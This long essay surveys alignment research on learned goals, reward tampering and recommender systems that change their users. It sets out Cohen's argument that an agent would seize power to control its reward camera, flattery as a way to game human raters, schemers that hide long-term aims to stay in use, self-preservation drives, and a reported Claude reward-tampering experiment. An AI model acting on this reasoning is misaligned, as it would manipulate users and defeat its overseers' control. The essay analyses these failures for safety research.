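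*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge, and adds that it can also make the adversary concentrate on levels where an agent does badly only because of randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its strategy alone. The failures in the maze games show that training may not reach this equilibrium in practice. If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary also needs some way to create them.

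The need for a correct reward is probably a bigger limitation when people provide the scores. If flattery gets the job-application assistant the highest possible rating for a poor letter, the measured regret is zero, and the adversary will never select that session. Minimizing regret can correct a proxy goal that earns too little reward in unusual situations, but not one that earns the highest reward.

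Armstrong and colleagues tried an approach that needs no reward in the new situations. Their system explored 50 levels with moved coins and produced two guesses about what the original reward was for, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the end of the level. A person can choose between the guesses by looking at an example image of each. After further training on the coin guess, the agent got 71.7 percent of the coins, up from 59.1 percent. The approach works only if the right goal is among the guesses and a person can recognize it, which would be harder for a subtle goal than for a coin.

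### Whether these agents have goals

The CoinRun agent may simply have learned to move right and jump when something is in the way, without having a goal in any interesting sense. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this view in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. The agent rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often after reaching the right-hand wall.

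Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper programs on the new levels to decide when the expert should take over. The program given the screen image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features did so 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it is also consistent with the agent having the goal of going right, since that goal doesn't require the coin.

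*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioral test for whether an agent intends an outcome. If the agent changes its behavior once the outcome is guaranteed, the outcome was part of the reason for that behavior. The usual CoinRun agent keeps going right when a coin is placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for going right. An agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end of the level in the same situation, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

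Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. A mouse that walks toward cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always draw finer distinctions. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason not to read too much into the word "goal", but an observer can still distinguish between descriptions that predict different behavior, as with the permeable wall.

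Langosco and colleagues' formal definition also compares models of behavior. It asks whether a path is more probable if a goal-directed agent produced it or if a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it:

p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | goal) × p(goal)

p(path | device) = Σ p(path | rule) × p(rule)

Each sum covers all the goals or rules under consideration. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while the agent model, on average, assigns its paths the higher probability. In a grid world, the calculated probability that a path came from an agent was 99.99 percent for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and about 7 percent for paths that mostly wandered at random. But Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths themselves, so they tested the definition, not the CoinRun agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic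 Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as "low reward."

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three measures of distance were correct in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The agent seemed to have both goals and to be more likely to pursue the cheese when it was nearby.

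Mini and colleagues found that 11 channels (grids of activations) about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely next move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent.

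Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the agent, which often went to the place the altered activation indicated and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the 11 channels were only part of the mechanism.

The maze network represented a target and found a way to it through different mazes, and changing the represented target changed the route. A fixed habit of moving up and right would not explain these results. They meet a modest definition of a learned goal, as an outcome that a system steers toward in varied situations, but they don't show that the network predicted and compared the consequences of its actions. Bush and colleagues found evidence of that kind of planning in their Sokoban player, but that network could carry information from one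 step to the next, which the CoinRun and maze agents could not. For the CoinRun agent, the evidence supports little more than a stable tendency to go right.

Behavior alone will be even harder to interpret in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design its environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the later case of a language model drawn to a useless key also requires examining the model's internals.

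These agents learned the wrong goal without needing a model of people, and they may not have been pursuing reward itself. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot it could follow. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept losing points. The agent could see its past rewards, so if it had been seeking reward, it would have had good reason to stop following the bot.

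## What an agent may learn to want when it models the source of its reward

The CoinRun agent saw only the pixels of its game, so it had little chance of finding out that a training process was scoring it. A more capable agent might work out where its scores come from and try to control the source, which in many real systems is a person.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. In the best-known reply, the researcher Alex Turner argues that training with reward doesn't generally produce agents that want reward. The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects which designs look safe.

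### The box and the camera

Cohen and his coauthors begin by supposing that the designers have a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number between 0 and 1. The designers point a camera at the box, software reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

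The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. It might conclude that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. Both models fit ordinary experience, since the two numbers differ only if something comes between the box and the camera.

| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Reward if the box model is true | Reward if the camera model is true |
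|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Better day | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Card reading "1" covers the lens | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

An agent that plans well will consider trying the card. Suppose that useful work earns 0.7 per step, that controlling the camera's view would earn 1 per step if the camera model is true, and that the test takes one step in which the agent earns nothing. If the agent has T steps left and gives the camera model a probability of p, testing changes its expected total by

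0.3 × p × (T − 1) − 0.7

With 5 steps left, the test is worth running only if p is above 58 percent, but with 1,000 steps left, the threshold falls to 0.23 percent. So an agent with a long future should test even a theory it thinks is probably false, if the test sacrifices little reward. The calculation leaves out the risk that someone notices the card and switches the agent off, but Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that avoid this risk.

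The test would show that reward follows the camera, because that is how the designers connected it. The agent would then do best by controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. Holding up a card would not be enough, since people would take it away. Cohen concludes that the agent would try to gain enough power to stop anyone from interfering, and would keep adding protection because even raising its chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would be an improvement. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

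The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't edit its own memory so that it always recorded the maximum reward. Cohen replied that the edit would last only until somebody noticed, so the agent would have to secure its computer as well.

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this failure because it suggests that more careful designers could have specified the reward correctly. The box already measures exactly what the designers want, but any measurement has to reach the agent through some physical process that the agent may be able to interfere with.

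### When a person supplies the reward

The argument also works if a person types how satisfied they are into a computer. The agent might conclude that reward depends on the person's satisfaction or on the number that arrives from the keyboard. Since a takeover would probably displease the person, an agent sure of the satisfaction model would have some reason to leave people in charge, which an agent that learned the keyboard model would lack.

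For the job-application assistant, the chain has several links:

quality of the letter → the man's opinion of it → the rating he types → the number the company records

The letter's quality, the man's opinion of it, and the recorded rating usually rise and fall together. But the assistant can easily separate the first two by attaching a compliment to a mediocre letter. If the rating goes up, the assistant has evidence that the rating depends on the man's opinion, and on the letter's quality only through that opinion. Manipulating the man and altering the company's records are interventions at different points in the same causal chain. Manipulation seems easier for the assistant to discover, because every reply affects the man's opinion, while the records are normally out of reach.

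One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that blocked cameras don't count by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent to disregard the result. Cohen answered that the signal to disregard it would also arrive through a physical channel. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer theory, that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody sends that signal. Enough such complications might make the theory too complex for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to try this.

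### Six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, and Cohen describes situations in which several of them fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Training gives it fixed habits or goals that it never questions |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Designers make it avoid untried actions |
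| It isn't heavily biased toward the box model from the start | The alternative is too complicated, as for a chess program |
| Experiments are cheap | The agent cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it enough power to secure its reward | It can only show text to someone in a sealed room |
| A much more capable agent beats a less capable one if winning is possible | Cohen thinks this one is fairly clear |

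A chess program could in principle model itself as running on a computer on Earth and getting reward whenever that computer registers a win. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler and fits the program's observations just as well, and a program that can only move pieces would struggle to test the difference. A hypothesis about the physical process that produces reward adds little complexity for an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers, cameras and people.

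Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. It considers many theories that fit its experience and judges each plan by the theory that predicts the worst result. For any radically new plan, at least one of these theories predicts low reward, so the agent keeps to familiar actions.

Another safeguard is to make the agent care only about the near future. But an agent that maximizes reward over the next hour might break the clock to keep the hour from ending. Cohen therefore suggests sealing the agent in a room with the person who rates it, and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens.

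The agent could still manipulate the person in the room into giving high ratings. Cohen accepts this, on the grounds that "the damage would be limited to the brain of the operator". That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a takeover, but the design doesn't help protect users from manipulation, because every user is in the operator's position.

### The case that agents don't want reward

The most disputed assumptions concern what training puts into an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) points out that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, so that the computations behind a well-scored action have more influence in similar situations later. The agent doesn't receive reward the way a worker receives wages. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations.

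Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about trash, cans and arm movements. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons and ignore trash.

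Turner argues that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that aim at it, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it, as going right did in CoinRun.

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end with a reward-maximizing policy, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Turner compares an agent that hasn't explored to a person who has never tried cocaine. The drug might be intensely rewarding to them, but their brain's learning process won't make them cross the world to get it. A real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every possible action, so it may never try the one that would teach it to want reward.

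Turner allows that an agent could want reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by construction, would seize control of its reward signal, but Turner doubts that practical training leads toward anything like AIXI. A note from 2023 limits the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. PlaNet, for instance, ranks its plans by predicted reward. Whether such an agent cares about the box or the camera still depends on what its reward predictor has learned to respond to.

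### Where the two sides disagree

Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about wording. Both Cohen and Turner would expect a chess program to keep playing chess, but Turner might say it just wants to win, while Cohen would say an enormous built-in bias has convinced it that reward comes from winning.

Cohen and Turner expect different things from an agent that has to discover its task as it goes. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen expects much economically valuable work to require such agents. Their main disagreement seems to be about whether the agent still needs feedback after training, since Cohen's agent always does, while Turner's robot learned during training to care about trash and needs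 no further instruction.

Cohen also doubts the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution is slow and selects only on real lives, so it could not adapt people to sperm banks before they existed. A training algorithm with a world model can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations occur.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a more direct objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that training should gradually favor an agent that picks the actions it expects to earn reward, because that agent will tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task. The two would score the same only if reward matched task completion almost perfectly.

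Lukas Finnveden distinguished two cases. If pursuing reward differs from doing the task only when the agent seizes the machinery that delivers reward, the agent may never learn to prefer reward, because it never tries seizing the machinery. But human raters always make small errors, so an agent trained by people can nearly always do slightly better by working out what a particular rater will like. Turner's argument is therefore much stronger against the prediction that a robot will seize its reward button than against the prediction that an assistant will learn to seek approval.

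Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of agents that plan with world models, argued that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward, a softer version of Turner's claim. After its first few successes, the agent might start wanting to complete the task, get the reward, or both. If it wants to complete the task and is clever enough to understand its training, it may avoid experiences that would teach it to want something else.

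Turner has since withdrawn one of the original essay's arguments, that agents have not yet learned about reward early in training and so have no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. In a 2025 correction on the website TurnTrout, Turner writes that this overlooked language models, which learn about reward from text before they are trained with it. A later TurnTrout essay adds that models may also have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and may behave accordingly.

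Turner still predicts that standard training won't produce what the essays call a reward optimizer. To prove this wrong, a system would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations, interfere with the reward signal itself, and have learned this behavior without instructions or demonstrations. As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

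This shows that tampering was rare in one model. It is little evidence of whether the model chose ordinary actions because they would score well, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for that. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 comes nearer to one, since changing the late model's beliefs about its grader changed what it did. But breaking a promise in order to finish a task does not interfere with the reward signal, so the result doesn't meet Turner's standard either. The agents that searched for their own scoring rules in 2026 are harder to reconcile with Turner's view.

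### How different motives survive the same training

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model sets out what these competing predictions have in common. It treats an agent as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. To work out which patterns will do well, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph of what the agent's actions bring about. For a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a grading model, a simplified version looks like this:

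action → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence after training → long-term outcomes

They define a motivation as a pattern that favors actions likely to lead to some outcome. To judge whether training will preserve it, one finds the outcome on the graph and asks whether pursuing that outcome would also give the pattern influence after training. The graph shows why the three kinds of motivation mentioned earlier can all do well:

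- **Reward-seeking.** An agent that pursues reward earns reward, so training strengthens the motivation directly.
- **A long-term hidden aim.** An agent might want some distant outcome, such as power or a world full of paperclips. It needs influence after training to bring this about, so it earns high reward as a means. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an agent a schemer.
- **A mixture of habits.** The agent might like passing tests, flattering graders and closing brackets, each in the situations where it pays. With the right balance, these habits together earn as much reward as the other two motives.

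An agent can also want something on a side branch of the graph, and whether that motive survives training can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, it will do so, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't, it has to earn a high reward to get a high number in the file, so training will strengthen the motive.

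An agent with the motive its designers intended may receive less reward than an agent with any of these motives. If some tests are faulty, an agent that passes only the correct ones will receive less reward than an agent that passes them all.

Several motives predict the same behavior in training, so we have to judge which is more likely on other grounds. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to learn than hundreds of habits, especially if its tasks vary widely. There are also far more possible long-term aims than kinds of reward-seeking, which some researchers take as a reason to expect schemers, agents that seek reward only while it serves a long-term aim. This counting argument is weak without an account of which networks training tends to find. However, a schemer needs an extra condition for when to seek reward. If that condition never changes what the agent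 does in training, it may fade, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward.

Developers could try to tell the motives apart by offering the agent control of its own score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this an honest test. The developers really give the AI full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container, and watch what it does.

| Motive | Why the job-application assistant gets high ratings | Likely response to an honest test |
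|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It is after the ratings | Sets its own rating to ten |
| Long-term hidden aim | High ratings keep it in use | Declines, so that the company will go on using it |
| Mixture of habits | Polish, praise and agreement each earn ratings | Hard to predict, since no habit covers the situation |

The test works only if the AI believes the offer. It also can't distinguish a schemer from an agent that wants to remain influential, since both would decline. Redwood Research warns that developers who train against failures on such tests may get an agent that has learned to distrust the offer, or one whose motives are harder to detect. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to take that risk.

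Agents that seek reward can also differ in how much of it they care about. Training often strengthens an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Redwood Research suggests that an agent that cares only about the return on its present action may be less likely to take over than one that cares about a whole episode. It could hardly seize power in a single action, and its separate actions would have less reason to cooperate. But caring only about that return gives little protection against flattery. In the earlier example, flattery earns 6 points and then 9 each time, while honest help earns 7 each time. If the return includes rewards from later sessions, flattery has the higher return whenever γ is above about one third, and reinforcement learning commonly uses values close to 1.

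The behavioral selection model leaves out what an agent might conclude by reflecting on its own goals, a significant gap that the researcher Oliver Habryka pointed out. A person who notices a craving for praise can decide to resist it, and a capable agent might likewise revise its motives in ways that its training record wouldn't predict. Mallen has accepted the criticism and writes that reflection may be the main cause of AI motivations. Turner's robot already reflects in this way, since it refuses to press the button after considering what pressing it would do to its own goals. Reflection could also lead an agent to turn a loose set of habits into a single ambitious aim.

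### LeCun's planner with a separate cost module

If training leaves an agent's motives so uncertain, designers might prefer to write the goal into an identifiable part of the system. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a paper on how machines could learn to reason and plan as efficiently as people and animals do.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a system with six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts what would follow, and the cost module scores the predicted states. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. Because the modules are differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change to a planned action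 would change the cost, and improve the plan accordingly.

In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) calls the cost module's output "discomfort". One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hardwired. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* compares it to hunger, thirst, pain and fear. The other part, a trainable critic, estimates future costs.

Turner's argument is weaker here because the agent is built to pursue low cost. But the box-and-camera problem arises again, because the cost module scores the agent's representation of the world, which the agent can change without improving the world.

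Byrnes argues that the design leaves the central alignment problem unsolved. Drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity would give the agent reasons to resist being switched off. LeCun also wants drives that make the agent kind to people, but the paper describes them only in passing. Byrnes therefore considers one way to build them. People would label video of the agent's surroundings by how well the humans in it seem to be doing, and engineers would train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

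The frozen network would then have to score scenes unlike any in its training. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin while they thank it for doing so. Or the agent might discover that films of happy people with certain odd textures score higher than any real person. The critic has a similar weakness, because an inventive agent compares a huge number of plans, many of them unprecedented, and will tend to find the ones the critic overrates.

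The heroin case is a crude form of preference manipulation. An agent driven to make people look content can satisfy that drive as well by changing them as by helping them.

One reader of Byrnes's critique replied that the cost module would read the world model's internal variables instead of raw video, which might make the module harder to fool with a film. But the world model keeps learning, so its variables may change meaning while the hardwired module stays the same. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's design that might answer some of Byrnes's objections.

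*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize reward tampering. In such a diagram, hardwiring the intrinsic cost blocks the path from the agent's actions to the scoring rule, but leaves open the path from those actions to the rule's inputs.

With separate modules, Byrnes notes, engineers would still know which one holds the world model, which holds the value estimates, and how each changes. They could therefore intervene in more ways than with a single network, as long as values and plans don't also develop inside the world model.

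### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio proposes leaving the goal out altogether. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions, but would not choose actions in order to bring anything about. One component generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Ideally, the probability it gives to an answer is an average over theories, weighted by how well each is supported:

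P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

If such a system were given the records of the box and the camera and assigned the two theories equal probability, it would, when asked, estimate a chance of about 50 percent that a card over the lens would raise the agent's reward. It would have no reason to put a card there, since it gains nothing from finding out. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

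Turner, on TurnTrout, criticizes Bengio for claiming that reinforcement learning is unsafe because it produces reward maximizers by definition. The case for a predictor without goals holds even if Turner is right, because training sometimes produces goals nobody intended, as it did in the maze and key-collecting games.

Richens and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to think that a predictor would develop goals. It shows that an agent needs a world model to pursue many goals competently, not that a world model produces goals. But a predictor also has to be trained, and much depends on how engineers train it. Cohen says on the podcast Hear This Idea that supervised learning resembles reinforcement learning for an agent that cares only about its next reward. If people score the predictor's answers, training favors answers that seem true to them, and a system that understands its judges may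 learn to persuade them. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training the system to explain data rather than to please people.

A system that predicts people well has to predict how they plan, so it may contain a planning process of its own. That process might begin to steer the system's answers. Byrnes thinks a hidden planner inside a world model is unlikely and that engineers could guard against one, at least in agents built from separate parts. A single large network would be harder to check.

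People could also supply the goal that a predictor lacks. A user who keeps asking which action is most likely to raise a client's ratings, and takes each suggested action, has built an agent around the predictor. If people see and respond to the predictions, the predictor can also change the behavior it is predicting, as recommender systems do.

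## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender system predicts what people will click on, and what it shows them affects what they click on later. It can therefore become more accurate either by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's data caused by its own outputs. Such a change isn't always bad, and it can be intended, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer. But if a news feed becomes more accurate by narrowing its readers' interests, it has changed what it has to predict without getting better at predicting.

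Researchers have built simulated recommenders that gain by changing their users, and tried several ways to prevent this. Experiments on a real platform show that feeds can change people's attitudes, but they don't show that any recommender learned to change attitudes because it gained from doing so.

### A prediction test with a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues designed a test so simple that a learner would almost certainly change its data if its training favored doing so. At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The penalty for each guess is the square of its error, which averages 1 + *g*² for a guess of *g*. The best guess for each number is therefore 0, and guessing 0 for both gives an average total penalty of 2 per step.

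The test also contains a loophole. Whenever the second guess is above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 on the next step. If a learner always guesses 0 for the first number and 0.51 for the second, its loss on the first step is about 2.26, because the first number still varies. From the second step on, its loss is 0 for the first number and 1 + 0.51², or about 1.26, for the second. Its total loss after two steps is about 3.52, compared with 4 for the intended guesses.

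A learner that guesses 0.51 minimizes exactly the loss the designers specified. It fails the test because they wanted it to predict the numbers without making them more predictable.

Ordinary training passes the test. It adjusts each guess to reduce the loss at the current step, where a second guess of 0.51 has a higher loss than a guess of 0, so training pushes the guess back down. The higher guess would reduce the loss on the other number one step later, but the algorithm doesn't attribute that reduction to the earlier guess. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden from the learner. It would be revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience came to act on it more often than chance would predict.

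An outer selection loop can reveal it. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Suppose one learner's second guess happens to stay above 0.5 for a few steps. Its loss is about 1.26, while the others' losses are about 2, so the outer loop copies it. Training keeps lowering each copy's second guess, but selection keeps favoring the copies whose guess is still above 0.5.

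Learners failed more often in larger populations, which are more likely to contain such an outlier, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select. The designers had changed only how training used the measure of performance, not the measure itself.

The learner in this test consists of two adjustable numbers. It has no world model, and the outer loop doesn't predict anything either. A system can therefore come to benefit from changing its environment without planning to, and without having a goal even in the weak sense that the maze agent had one.

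### When myopic training isn't myopic

The reward for changing a user comes only later, so an obvious safeguard is myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate reward. In their second test, Krueger and colleagues check whether a learner trained this way ignores the future. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
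|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. A learner that always defects averages −½ per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating here stands for giving up immediate reward to change the environment for more reward later, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

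Myopic learners almost always passed when they trained alone, but large populations under an outer loop often failed. This is partly because the outer loop compares learners over a longer period than their own training covers. When Krueger and colleagues used an outer loop that instead maximized total reward over each interval, learners failed only if the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced failures even with one-step intervals, so the failures must also have another cause. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns ½, and the outer loop copies it. On the next step it earns −½, the lowest score in the group, and the outer loop replaces it. Defection does not spread easily because a learner's last move usually affects its own next score.

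The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, a myopic version learned to cooperate most of the time, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly defected right after defecting, when the reward is −½, and mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when the reward is 0. As a result, its estimate of the value of cooperating ended up about as high as its estimate for defecting.

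Designers can't make a system myopic just by setting its training algorithm to ignore future rewards. They also have to check whether any other part of the process favors systems that have benefited from their own earlier effects. The A/B tests that companies often run can do this. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the version that does best. If each group stays with its version for weeks, a version that makes its users easier to please will score higher as a result, even if it was trained only to get the next click.

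### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the benefit then goes to the next learner to arrive, which may be a competitor. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and none of the Q-learning runs ended with the learner mostly cooperating. It worked least well with 10 learners and one-step intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

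It did not work in a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrived, and a small neural network chose the article to put at the top. Seeing an article always increased that type of user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Every ten steps, an outer loop selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy.

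Recommenders under the outer loop became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. In most runs, a single type of user eventually took over the audience. Some change was inevitable because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw, so comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Those under the outer loop caused more change than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could take advantage of the incentive.

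Context swapping made no significant difference to this drift. The copies of the feed started with the same users but diverged, so readers in one copy might come to prefer sports while readers in another came to prefer politics. A recommender that kept moving between copies had to serve all these audiences. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't suit this kind of environment.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the experiment and found another reason. Rotation slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift. But the variety eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people their favorite topic more often, which in this simulation strengthens their interest in it. They also point out that a learner returns to each environment after a full rotation, so the method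 only weakens the incentive.

Another drawback of rotation in a real service is that it would discourage earning a user's loyalty as much as it would discourage manipulation, because no version of the recommender could stay with a person long enough to benefit from serving them well.

### Forecasting how a recommender will change its users

Designers could estimate how a recommender would affect people and penalize it for effects they distrust. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this before a new recommender is released to the public.

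The main difficulty is that a company can record clicks but not preferences. Carroll and colleagues start from an assumed rule for how preferences produce clicks:

P(click on an item) ∝ (item's share of the screen) × e^(*β* × match)

"Match" measures how well the item fits the person's current preferences, and *β* measures how predictably the person chooses. A neural network takes a user's past screens and clicks and assigns probabilities to what the user might prefer now. The rule turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded clicks. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change in response to what people see.

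The network can then simulate users of an untested recommender. The simulation begins with a real user's history and estimates that user's current preferences. The new recommender picks a screen, the click rule picks a click, and the simulation adds both to the history and repeats the process. Many runs for many users forecast how their preferences would change.

Nobody can check such a forecast against real people's inner preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and generated 10,000 ten-step histories. The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how the preferences changed.

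The artificial users started with preferences near 130 degrees but chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by shifting their preferences toward those angles. A policy trained for long-term engagement moved preferences far from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. A myopic policy still changed preferences in a similar way, though less, because even a system with no reason to change people can do so as a side effect.

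To decide which preference changes to penalize, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", the changes they are willing to trust. In the first, the user's initial preferences stay the same. In the second, they change as they would under a recommender that chose items at random, a rough substitute for how people would develop without a recommender steering them. A policy's total score is its actual engagement plus how much the user would have valued the chosen items under each of the two safe shifts.

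| Policy | Value under actual preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy scores highest on engagement alone, but the items its users ended up with had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Its total is 35 percent below the myopic policy's, which is 40 percent below the penalized policy's.

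The penalized policy's lead is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximize the same total that the comparison uses. The score also ranked the two unpenalized policies in the same order as the visible changes in their users, which is more informative. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would exploit its incentive, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how large the problem is elsewhere.

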